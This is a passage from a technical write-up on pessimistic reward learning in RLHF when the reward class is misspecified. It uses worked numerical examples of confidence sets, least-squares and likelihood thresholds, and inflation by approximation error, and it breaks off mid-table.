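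Both of these counterexamples depend on unbounded likelihood ratios. With preference labels, bounded rewards keep the ratios bounded because they keep the sigmoid away from 0 and 1. The remaining counterexample has bounded ratios. The true probability is just above 1/2, and the class contains only 1/4 and 3/4. Park and colleagues prove that the confidence set excludes the projection, 3/4, with probability above 1/8 when the sample size $n$ is large and the excess over 1/2 is small compared with $1/n$.

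This example translates directly into preferences. Let response $x$ beat response $y$ with probability 0.50001, so that its true reward is higher by only 0.00004. The class has two members. Reward $r_+$ puts $x$ ahead by $\log 3\approx1.10$, which implies a win rate of 3/4, and $r_-$ puts $y$ ahead by the same amount, which implies 1/4. The data projection is $r_+$, by a very small margin. If $x$ wins $S$ of $N$ comparisons, the log-likelihood of $r_-$ exceeds that of $r_+$ by

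$$\Big[S\log\tfrac14+(N-S)\log\tfrac34\Big]-\Big[S\log\tfrac34+(N-S)\log\tfrac14\Big]=(N-2S)\log 3.$$

With two candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the usual slack is $\zeta=\log(2/0.05)\approx3.7$. FREEHAND drops $r_+$ when $(N-2S)\log3>3.7$, or $N-2S>3.36$. For $N=10{,}000$ this means that $x$ wins at most 4,998 times. The number of wins has mean 5,000.1 and standard deviation 50, so by the normal approximation, with a continuity correction,

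$$P(S\le4998)\approx\Phi\Big(\frac{4998.5-5000.1}{50}\Big)=\Phi(-0.032)\approx0.49,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The nominal error rate was 5%, and the set loses the better reward about half the time. Splitting the data lowers the rate to about 24%, because the pilot must favour $r_-$ on one half and the other half must then reject $r_+$.

The slack must exceed the 95th percentile of $(N-2S)\log3$ to bring the rate down to 5%. The quantity $N-2S$ has mean −0.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt N=100$, so its 95th percentile is about 164, and the slack must be about 164 × 1.10 ≈ 180. For a million labels, it must be about 1,800. The difference between two nearly tied log-likelihoods is a random walk whose typical size grows like $\sqrt N$, while the usual slack stays at 3.7. Park and colleagues make the same point per label, where the standard threshold shrinks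 like $1/n$ and one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ restores coverage in this example.

Raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, a common suggestion for making inference robust, does not help enough. *Universal Inference* shows that its guarantee still holds after this change when the model is correct. In the example, a power $\eta$ divides the usual slack by $\eta$, so a slack of 180 requires $\eta\approx0.02$ at 10,000 labels, and $\eta$ must keep decreasing as the number of labels grows.

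The learner loses almost no true reward here, because the two responses have nearly equal true rewards, but its certificate is wrong. If the reference policy always produces $x$ and only $r_-$ remains in the set, the learner switches to $y$ and computes a worst-case lead of 1.10, when the true lead is slightly negative. With both rewards in the set, the worst-case lead of $y$ would be −1.10 and the learner would stay with $x$.

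For any fixed win rate above 1/2, enough data makes losing $r_+$ unlikely. Reducing the chance to 5% takes roughly 6,500 labels if $x$ wins 51% of the time, and about 7 billion if $x$ wins 50.001% of the time.

The example also needs two rewards that fit almost equally well but are far apart. In smooth parametric models, a near tie is usually between the projection and its close neighbours, and the fitted model moves toward the projection as data accumulate. Takatsu shows that under standard regularity conditions, even when the model is wrong, the universal set can contain the projection with probability approaching one, well above the nominal level. So for a linear reward class with a moderate number of features, the confidence set will probably contain the data projection, though how much protection this gives depends on how good that projection is.

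### A better fit that ranks the wrong action first

The next example adapts the two-member class that Amortila and colleagues use to show that least squares can prefer the worse member. The data are numerical ratings of two actions, with 99% of the ratings for action B and 1% for action A. The reward class has two members, $f_1$ and $f_2$.

| Action | Share of data | True reward | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
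|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| B | 99% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Reward $f_1$ is wrong by 0.05 on both actions and ranks B first, which is correct. Reward $f_2$ is exact on B but overrates A by 0.49, and ranks A first. A policy that follows $f_2$ earns 0 where 0.30 was available. The mean squared errors on the data are

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1:&\quad 0.01\times0.05^2+0.99\times0.05^2=0.0025,\\
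f_2:&\quad 0.01\times0.49^2+0.99\times0^2\approx0.0024.
\end{aligned}$$

The uniform approximator is $f_1$ and the data projection is $f_2$.

A pessimistic learner does better as long as both rewards are in the set. The worst-case values are then 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, so the learner picks B. If only $f_2$ is left, the values are 0.49 for A and 0.30 for B, so it picks A.

A least-squares version space keeps every reward whose total squared error is within a set slack of the smallest total. As with the likelihood, the usual slack depends on the size of the class and the confidence level but not on the number of ratings $n$, so the slack per rating shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose the slack is 3.7 and the rating noise has standard deviation 0.1. The total for $f_1$ exceeds the total for $f_2$ by $0.000099\,n$ on average, which passes 3.7 at about 37,000 ratings.

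Chance also matters. For one rating, the difference in squared error has a variance of about 0.00075. Of this, 0.00057 comes from whether the rating is for A or B, and $4\times0.1^2\times0.0044\approx0.00018$ comes from noise, where 0.0044 is the mean squared difference between the two rewards. The standard deviation of the total is therefore about $0.0273\sqrt n$. The normal approximation gives these probabilities:

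| Ratings | Both kept | Only $f_1$ kept | Only $f_2$ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 6% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The learner picks the right action 84% of the time with 10,000 ratings but almost never with a million, because the confidence set shrinks as data grows and eventually excludes the only reward that protected the learner. In the realizable case, the same shrinking makes the guarantee improve with data.

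Amortila and colleagues call the general effect misspecification amplification. With $C_\infty$ again the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the data's, their Proposition 2.1 bounds the squared error of least squares under the policy by a constant times

$$C_\infty\,\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{C_\infty\log(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $M$ is the number of members in the class. Only the second term shrinks with more data. Their Proposition 2.2, which rests on the two-member class, shows that least squares cannot avoid the first term in the worst case, as long as $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_\infty\le1/2$. For a policy that always picks A, $C_\infty=100$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.05$, so $C_\infty\varepsilon_\infty^2=0.25$, and the squared error of $f_2$ on A is 0.24.

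The example also works when $f_2$ fits the data much better than $f_1$. If $f_2$ gives A any value between 0.30 and 0.50, it ranks A first and still fits better than $f_1$. At 0.35, its mean squared error is about half that of $f_1$, and far fewer ratings are enough to exclude $f_1$.

Making the class convex does not solve the problem either. It restores the likelihood-ratio step and helps the set keep its data projection, but in this case the data projection is the wrong reward to keep. Amortila and colleagues show that the problem remains for the star algorithm, which picks the best mixture of the fitted function and another member of the class. In their construction the best mixture is half and half, and its squared error is $\tfrac14(\sqrt{C_\infty}+1)^2\varepsilon_\infty^2$, which still grows with $C_\infty$. With the numbers used here, the best mixture gives A about 0.275 and B about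 0.276. This ranks B first, but the gap is less than 0.001 when the true gap is 0.30, and the error on A is still more than five times $\varepsilon_\infty$.

### The same failure with comparisons

Preference data can produce the same result. Suppose every comparison is between A or B and a fixed third response whose true reward is 0, which both $f_1$ and $f_2$ score correctly. As before, 99% of the comparisons involve B. The average KL divergence from the true label probabilities is 0.000306 nats per label for $f_1$ and 0.000297 for $f_2$, so $f_2$ again has the higher expected log-likelihood. Binary labels carry little information about such small differences in reward, so the expected gap in total log-likelihood exceeds a slack of 3.7 only after about 400,000 labels. If $f_2$ gives A a reward of 0.35 instead of 0.49, about 24,000 labels are enough.

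None of these labels compares A with B directly, though that comparison decides the policy. In the version with 0.35, replacing about 1% of the data with direct comparisons of A and B would make $f_1$ the better fit. With two actions, it is obvious which comparison to add, but a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and nobody knows beforehand which ones optimization will favour.

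The confidence set also loses the uniform approximator when the class is smooth, as in the example with short, medium and long answers. When 80% of comparisons are between the short and medium answers, the data projection has slope −0.20 and the uniform approximator has slope 1. The uniform approximator's expected log-likelihood is 0.22 nats per label lower than the data projection's, so with a slack of 10 it leaves the set after about 45 comparisons on average. The reward with slope zero is only 0.0062 nats per label lower, so it stays until about 1,600 comparisons. After that, every reward left in the set has a negative slope and ranks the short answer first, although the long answer is the best. Pessimism over this set then gives the same wrong choice as trusting the fitted reward.

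Methods still rely on the assumption that the reward class contains the true reward, which is false here. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic so that developers can optimize a policy against it without further regularization, but the theorem supporting the method makes this assumption. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also makes it, but acknowledges that under misspecification the error bounds must include the approximation error, which need not vanish with more preference data.

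### Why the set gives no warning

FREEHAND's confidence set is never empty, however poorly the reward class fits, so a developer can't rely on an empty set to reveal bad misspecification. FREEHAND compares each reward with the best-fitting member of the class, and that member is always within the threshold of itself. The universal set always contains its pilot estimate for the same reason.

The learner can't detect the problem from the size of the set either. After a million ratings in the example with A and B, the set almost certainly contains only $f_2$. Every policy's worst-case and best-case values are then equal, so the learner appears to have no uncertainty about A, even though it overestimates A's reward by 0.49. A narrow set means that the data are sufficient to distinguish the best-fitting member of the class from the other members. If the true reward is outside the class, this is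 no evidence that the best-fitting member is accurate. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* makes the related point that the common practice of fitting a linear reward on top of a frozen neural network does not establish that the true reward is linear in the network's features.

An absolute threshold keeps a reward only if it fits about as well as the true reward should, rather than comparing it with other rewards. If the rating noise is known to have variance 0.01, the true reward has a mean squared error close to 0.01 on the observed ratings. With 10,000 ratings, a cutoff of 0.0103 would keep the true reward about 98% of the time if it were in the class. The expected mean squared errors of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 0.0125 and 0.0124, so the cutoff almost certainly rejects both. The set is then empty, and the developer can conclude that either the class or the assumed noise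 level is wrong. At the same sample size, the relative threshold usually keeps both rewards, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

Preference labels don't require a separate noise estimate, because under Bradley–Terry each reward predicts how random the labels should be. In the example with win rates of 1/4 and 3/4, $r_+$ predicts about 7,500 wins for $x$ in 10,000 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 43, and $r_-$ predicts about 2,500. The actual number is close to 5,000, more than fifty standard deviations from either prediction. The relative threshold doesn't account for this poor fit and keeps whichever reward happens to fit the labels better.

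The check is that easy only because every label concerns the same pair. Most preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair, so a developer would have to group comparisons and test whether the predicted win rates match the observed ones in each group. Misfit on a rare kind of response can go unnoticed in a large group. No test on the data, including an absolute threshold, detects errors on responses that the data omit.

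An empty set also leaves the learner without a worst-case value to maximize. The developer can have the learner fall back on the reference policy, or can loosen the cutoff. But if the developer loosens it only until some reward passes, $f_2$ will usually pass first, because it fits slightly better, and the learner will pick A again. To admit $f_1$ as well, the developer has to allow an excess error of $0.0025=\varepsilon_\infty^2$ per rating, however many ratings there are. Setting that allowance requires knowing or assuming the size of the approximation error.

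## Enlarging the set by the approximation error

A developer who is willing to assume a value for the approximation error can use it to repair the lower bound through two forms of inflation. The first raises the threshold so that more members of the class, including the uniform approximator, stay in the set however much data arrives. The second subtracts an extra penalty from the worst-case values to cover the remaining distance from the uniform approximator to the true reward, which no threshold can remove. Here $\varepsilon$ denotes the sup-norm error $\varepsilon_\infty$.

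### Threshold and penalty

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two sources of error separately for an online learner with the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The algorithm adds a bonus of $\beta U+\varepsilon$ to each response's estimated reward. The factor $U$ is large for responses on which members of the class can disagree even though they agree on past data. The proof first bounds the distance from the fitted reward to the uniform approximator, and the added $\varepsilon$ covers the distance from that approximator to the true reward. A pessimistic learner would subtract such terms.

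Adding $\varepsilon$ to every response's reward barely changes the policy that Hong and colleagues compute. The policy weights each response by the exponential of its reward, so a common constant cancels, except where the algorithm clips rewards to their allowed range. Similarly, subtracting the same number from every policy's worst-case value lowers all the bounds equally, which corrects the value that a pessimistic learner certifies without changing which policy it chooses. Changing the threshold can change that choice.

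### Squared-loss sets

For least squares on numerical ratings, the natural allowance is $\varepsilon^2$ per rating. The uniform approximator has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ against the true reward, and no member's error can be negative. So on average its squared error exceeds that of the best fit by at most $\varepsilon^2$ per rating. Noise in the ratings can widen the gap, which is why proofs use larger constants.

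Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for multi-step problems. Their version space keeps every function whose average squared loss exceeds the smallest by at most

$$\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ count the candidate functions and policies. The quantity $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is already a squared error, and in a one-step problem it is at most $\varepsilon^2$. More data shrinks only the left-hand term. Xie and colleagues choose this threshold so that the best approximation stays in the set, and they note that the learner must know $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ to use it.

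Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, measure distance from the fitted function instead of excess loss. They keep every function whose predictions on the data are close enough to the fitted ones, and the total squared distance they allow includes $8\varepsilon^2$ per observation. A short calculation shows where such a term comes from. On observation $i$, let $g_i$ be the fitted function minus the uniform approximator, and let $e_i$ be the true reward minus the uniform approximator, so that $|e_i|\le\varepsilon$. Without noise, the fitted function has a squared loss no higher than the uniform approximator's:

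$$\sum_i(g_i-e_i)^2\le\sum_i e_i^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_i g_i^2\le2\sum_i g_ie_i\le2\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\Big(\sum_i g_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Dividing by the square root and squaring gives $\sum_i g_i^2\le4\varepsilon^2n$. The larger constant leaves room for noise.

In the earlier example with actions A and B, A has 1% of the ratings and $\varepsilon=0.05$. With the usual slack and a million ratings, only $f_2$ stayed in the set, and the learner picked A. If the developer adds 0.0025 per rating to the threshold, $f_1$ has practically no chance of being excluded, because it trails $f_2$ by about 0.0001 per rating on average. Both rewards then stay in the set, and the learner picks B.

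| | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation, only $f_2$ left | 0.49 | 0.30 | A |
| Penalty of 0.05 only | 0.44 | 0.25 | A |
| Higher threshold only | 0.05 | 0.25 | B |
| Higher threshold and penalty of 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | B |
| True reward | 0 | 0.30 | B |

The higher threshold is enough to produce the right choice, but the bound for A is then 0.05, which is above its true reward of 0. Subtracting a penalty of 0.05 as well makes both bounds valid. The penalty alone is not enough, because without the higher threshold the set excludes $f_1$, and the worst case over that set overstates A's reward by far more than $\varepsilon$.

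The allowance of 0.0025 is about 25 times what $f_1$ needs. The excess does no harm in a class with two members, but it can in a larger class. If a response makes up a share $p$ of the data, an allowance of $a$ per rating can admit a reward that is wrong by $\sqrt{a/p}$ on that response and exact on all others. For A, an allowance of 0.0025 admits an error of 0.5. With the factor of 39 from Xie and colleagues' theorem, the allowance is about 0.098 and the admissible error is 3.1, about three times the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The constants in these theorems are large enough to cover every problem, so they are a poor guide to setting the allowance for a particular one.

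### Linear rewards

For a linear class, the set is usually an ellipsoid of parameter vectors around the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$. Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameters of a linear reward within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that with high probability, for every feature vector $\phi$,

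$$|\phi^\top(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)|\le\big(1+R\sqrt{2d\iota}+\varepsilon\sqrt n\big)\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

Here $R$ is the scale of the noise, $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor, and $n$ is the number of observations in the fit. The bracketed expression is the radius of the ellipsoid. Chan and colleagues add the same $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to their radius. This term arises because least squares projects the data onto the predictions the class can make. The approximation errors on $n$ observations form a vector of length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and a projection cannot make it longer.

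With $d=100$ features and noise of standard deviation one, the statistical part of the radius is about $\sqrt d=10$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the added term is 5 at 10,000 observations, 10 at 40,000 and 50 at a million, so it exceeds the statistical part beyond about 40,000 observations. The ellipsoid in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* has no such term because its derivation assumes realizability.

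The larger radius still covers only the distance to $\bar\theta$. When Zhang and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the wrong action, they add a separate $2\varepsilon$ for the distance from the linear reward to the true one. An LCB needs both parts to meet the condition that Jin and colleagues set for a valid penalty. With $\beta$ as the usual statistical radius, the penalty becomes

$$\Gamma(\tau)=(\beta+\varepsilon\sqrt n)\sqrt{\phi(\tau)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(\tau)}+\varepsilon.$$

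### Likelihood sets

The likelihood-ratio argument of Zhan and colleagues also implies a threshold for a misspecified class, provided that the Bradley–Terry link is correct. The derivation compares a candidate $r$ with the uniform approximator $\bar r$ by going through the true label probabilities $P^*$:

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\log\frac{P_r(o^n)}{P_{\bar r}(o^n)}=\sum_{n=1}^N\log\frac{P_r(o^n)}{P^*(o^n)}+\sum_{n=1}^N\log\frac{P^*(o^n)}{P_{\bar r}(o^n)}.$$

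As in the realizable case, the sum with $P^*$ in the denominator stays below $\log(M/\delta)$ for all $M$ members of the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. This step requires $P^*$ to be the true label distribution but does not require $r^*$ to be in the class.

The remaining sum measures how badly the uniform approximator $\bar r$ fits. Its mean per comparison is the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to those under $\bar r$. Under Bradley–Terry, that divergence is at most one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. Since $\bar r$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on each response, it is off by at most $2\varepsilon$ on a difference, and the divergence is at most $(2\varepsilon)^2/8=\varepsilon^2/2$ per comparison.

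Chance can make the sum larger than its mean. For a given pair, the two possible labels give values of $\log(P^*/P_{\bar r})$ that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum exceeds its mean by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2N\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and this is never more than $N\varepsilon^2/2+\log(1/\delta)$. Adding the pieces gives

$$\zeta=\log\frac{M}{\delta}+\log\frac1\delta+N\varepsilon^2,$$

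which keeps the uniform approximator in the set with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithms add up to about 20. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the new term passes 20 at 8,000 comparisons and reaches 2,500 at a million.

If the Bradley–Terry link is wrong, as in Xing's cyclic example, $\varepsilon$ no longer bounds the misfit. The slack would then need another term for the preference model's misfit, and information about the reward class alone cannot determine that term.

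### How wide the enlarged set becomes

A lower bound is useful only if it is not too far below the estimate. In a linear class, the distance between them for a given response, here called the width, is the radius times $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. The average of $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ over the data is $d/n$, apart from a small effect of regularization, because the sum over all $n$ observations is the trace of a $d\times d$ identity matrix. With unit noise and no logarithmic factors, the width for a typical response is

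$$\big(\sqrt d+\varepsilon\sqrt n\big)\sqrt{\frac dn}=\frac d{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

The sampling part of the width shrinks as data accumulate, but the part due to approximation error does not. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the width never falls below 0.5. If the data cover a direction 100 times less well, $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ is 100 times larger and both parts of the width are ten times larger.

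| Observations | Sampling part | Approximation part | Typical direction | Covered 100 times less well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 5.1 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a width of 0.5 still separates a few very good responses from very bad ones, but a width of 5 is useless.

With comparison data, the floor is about twice as high. Even if the slack is only the mean misfit of $N\varepsilon^2/2$, the likelihood set contains every parameter vector within $2\varepsilon\sqrt N$ of the fit, as long as its rewards stay in the allowed range. This again follows because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The worst-case lead in a typical direction is then about 1.0 below the estimated lead, although no true lead can be larger than 1.

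Choosing the data well removes the part of this floor caused by poorly covered directions, but not the factor $\sqrt d$. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) considers a learner that, unlike an offline learner, chooses which actions to try and observes their rewards without noise. If this learner tries a small, well-spread set of actions and fits least squares, its error on every action is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.76 for the numbers above.

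They also show that for some features no learner can do much better. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for a number of nearly perpendicular unit vectors that grows exponentially with $d$. Give each action one of these vectors, and let a single action have reward 1 and all others 0. The linear function whose parameter vector equals the good action's features gives that action exactly 1 and every other action nearly 0, so the class has a small uniform error. Yet every action except the good one returns 0, so the learner has to search through them one by one. After rescaling, finding an action within $\delta$ of the best can take at least

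$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{d-1}8\Big(\frac\varepsilon\delta\Big)^2\Big)$$

trials on average. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is about 11 trials for 100 features and about $2\times10^{13}$ for 1,000. So at 100 features the lower bound is too weak to prove that the floor of 0.5 is necessary, while at 1,000 features the barrier is real.

The average error is much smaller. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the mean squared error of a linear fit under the data distribution is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, with no factor of $d$ on the approximation error. With enough data, errors as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ can therefore affect only about $1/d$ of the data, or 1% when $d=100$. The set still has to be wide because the location of these errors is unknown, and a policy optimized for high rewards may well reach them. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*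 (2023) studies whether the error can be brought below $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ when only a few of the features matter.

Zhang and colleagues relate the floor to the gap $\Delta$ between the best action and the next best. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a linear contextual bandit is efficiently learnable if $\varepsilon$ is below $\Delta/\sqrt d$, and that efficient learning is impossible in general if $\varepsilon$ is above it. For a linear reward on 4,096 features from a language model's last hidden layer, a gap of 0.1 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0016. That is a demanding standard for a model of human preferences, but it covers the worst case, and a particular set of features may allow a much larger $\varepsilon$.

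Throwing data away can reduce the extra width in poorly covered directions. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ grows with every observation, including near-duplicates of common responses. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm fits only to observations for which $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is at least some cutoff $\gamma$ on arrival, and they prove that at most about $16d/\gamma^2$ observations qualify, up to a logarithm. For any response below the cutoff, the approximation part of the width is then at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{16d/\gamma^2}\times\gamma=4\varepsilon\sqrt d$, again up to a logarithm, regardless of how common similar responses were in the original data. An offline learner could thin its dataset in the same way, but this would increase sampling error and would not help in directions that the data barely contain.

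### What the learner does with a vacuous set

A set is vacuous when its worst-case values no longer distinguish policies. Under FREEHAND, the policy then stays close to the reference. The example with short, medium and long answers makes this closeness precise. The true rewards of these answers are 1, 0 and 3, the class contains linear functions of length, and $\varepsilon=1$. When 80% of comparisons are between short and medium answers, the uninflated set contains only functions with negative slopes, so the learner picks the short answer.

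Suppose the developer allows $\varepsilon^2/2=0.5$ nats per comparison. With unlimited data, the set then contains every slope from about −2.25 to 1.68. A policy's lead over the reference is the slope times the difference in their average answer lengths. If those averages differ, some slope in the set makes the lead negative. The highest worst-case lead is therefore zero, which the reference itself achieves.

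A smaller allowance would not help on this dataset. The uniform approximator trails the best fit by 0.22 nats per comparison and slope zero trails it by only 0.0062, so any likelihood set that keeps the uniform approximator also contains slopes of both signs. Enlarging the set therefore leaves the learner with no answer instead of a confident wrong one. If the three pairs are equally common, the uniform approximator trails by 0.011 and slope zero by 0.114. An allowance between these two numbers keeps the uniform approximator and only positive slopes, so the learner correctly picks the long answer. The general formula allows 0.5, which would make this set vacuous as well.

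FREEHAND may not fall back to the reference, because other policies can tie with it. Suppose the reference gives the short and long answers half the time each, for an average true reward of 2. A policy that always gives the medium answer has the same average length, so its lead over the reference is zero under every linear reward. FREEHAND's objective is therefore the same for both policies, although the medium answer has a true reward of 0. The loss of 2 equals $2\varepsilon$, the most that a policy can lose against the reference while the uniform approximator is in the set.

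The uniform approximator's error on a policy's lead over the reference is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the share of probability that the policy moves to different responses. An extra penalty of this size leaves the reference at zero and gives the medium-only policy a worst-case lead of −2, so the learner keeps the reference.

An LCB has no reference term, and when its penalties are too large it favours whatever is most common in the data. In Jin and colleagues' bandit, the penalty for an action with $N(a)$ observations is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$. Overly large penalties also favour the most common group if a reward class gives one value to each of three groups of responses, while true rewards within a group differ from that value by up to $\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, the inflated penalty for a group with share $p$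 is $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$, plus an $\varepsilon$ that is the same for every group and so does not affect the choice.

| Group | Share of data | Estimated reward | LCB, ε = 0.1 | LCB, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.05 |

The last two columns leave out the common $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the learner picks the third group, which has the highest estimate. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ it picks the first group because that group has the most data. Picking the first group differs from keeping the reference. If the reference generated the data and the estimates are correct averages, the reference earns 0.57 and the learner's policy earns about 0.50.

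In this example the ellipsoid makes the penalty larger than necessary. The average approximation error within a group cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, whatever the group's share, so a penalty of $\varepsilon$ would suffice in place of $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. An intermediate step in Lattimore and colleagues' proof suggests a sharper general penalty, $\varepsilon\sum_i|\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i|$, where $\phi_i$ are the features of the observations. A developer can compute it from the features alone. It equals $\varepsilon$ for the three groups, but for dense Gaussian features it is still about 80% of the ellipsoid's penalty, $\varepsilon\sqrt n\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, so most of the floor remains.

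### Whether this is more than inaction

If the enlarged set only yields the reference policy again, the developer could have deployed that policy without collecting any preferences. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees of this kind can degrade to no improvement over the policy that collected the data. They also warn that too much pessimism can do as much harm as too little, because it rules out good policies.

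A pessimistic learner with a vacuous set may turn down a large likely gain. The set contains a reward under which almost any change from the reference is bad, and that reward may decide the learner's choice even though it fits the data badly and stayed in the set only because of the allowance. This is a much worse trade than the one in the usual defence of pessimism, where the learner gives up little in return for protection. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a pessimistic learner sacrifices a negligible amount if one candidate model is true and avoids a loss of 1 if the other is.

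The value of the fallback depends on the reference. In the three-answer example with the 80% mix, the uninflated learner picks the short answer and earns 1. If the reference always gives the long answer, staying with it earns 3, so inflation prevents a serious mistake. If the reference always gives the medium answer, staying with it earns 0, and the learner would have done better using the wrong reward model without inflation. Keeping the reference is reasonable when it is a language model that developers have already tested and found acceptable, but it defeats the purpose of training when the starting model is weak.

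The objection is also weaker when the set is wide in only some directions. In a linear class, a policy's worst-case lead depends on how its average features differ from those of the reference. The learner can change the features that the data cover well and leave the others at the reference's average. It gives up all improvement only if the estimated gain is below the width in every direction. This becomes more likely as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ approaches the range of the rewards.

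A learner can also avoid the fallback by minimizing worst-case regret, the most it could fall short of the best policy under any reward in the set. Jiang and Xie show that this criterion can choose a different policy than the usual criterion does, and that randomizing between two equally risky actions can halve the worst-case regret. For slopes between −2.25 and 1.68, one policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the long answer 43% of the time and the short answer otherwise. Its true reward is about 1.9, well above that of a reference that always gives the medium answer. But the learner would choose the same mixture if the reference always gave the long answer, and the mixture's true reward would then be about 1.1 below the reference's.

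## Whether pessimism still guards against overoptimization

FREEHAND's regret argument uses the presence of the true reward in the confidence set only once, to show that the chosen policy's worst-case lead cannot exceed its true lead. Without that step, the same algebra gives

$$V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ \big[V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-L(\pi_{\text{comp}})\big]+\big[L(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\big].$$

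The first bracket is how much the worst case undervalues the comparator, and the second is how much it overvalues the learned policy. The second bracket therefore measures overoptimization. Under realizability, it is at most zero. When the class is misspecified, its size depends on which rewards stay in the set and on any penalty the developer adds.

### With no inflation

Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, bound the regret of a pessimistic learner that makes no allowance for approximation error. The learner fits a linear reward to $n$ numerical ratings and gives each response an LCB, the estimate minus $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$. Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data plus a little regularization, and $\beta$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Let $\tilde r$ be the linear reward closest in mean square to the true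 reward on the responses in the dataset, which makes it the data projection for that dataset. If the noise and the parameters of $\tilde r$ are bounded, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret against any comparator is at most

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{comp}}}|r^*-\tilde r|+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}|\tilde r-r^*|}_{\text{approximation}}\ +\ \underbrace{2\beta}_{\text{complexity}}\cdot\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{comp}}}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}}_{\text{coverage}}.$$

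The coverage term involves only the comparator, as in the realizable case. The approximation term also involves the learned policy $\hat\pi$, so good data on the comparator are no longer enough. The learner chooses $\hat\pi$ by searching for high estimated reward, which favours responses whose reward $\tilde r$ overestimates.

The penalty in this theorem has no $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ term, unlike the radius used by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from the estimate to the uniform approximator, whereas Lee and colleagues measure the distance to the data projection. On the data, the errors of the data projection are orthogonal to every feature, so they cancel out of the estimation error, leaving only noise. The bias reappears in the approximation term. The proof starts from signed errors, which shows that only undervaluing the comparator and overvaluing the learned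 policy do harm.

Suppose a reward class contains every linear function of an answer's length. A little extra length improves an answer, but a lot makes it worse.

| Answer | Words | Share of ratings | True reward | Uniform approximator | Data projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 | 49.95% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fuller | 200 | 49.95% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Rambling | 1,100 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

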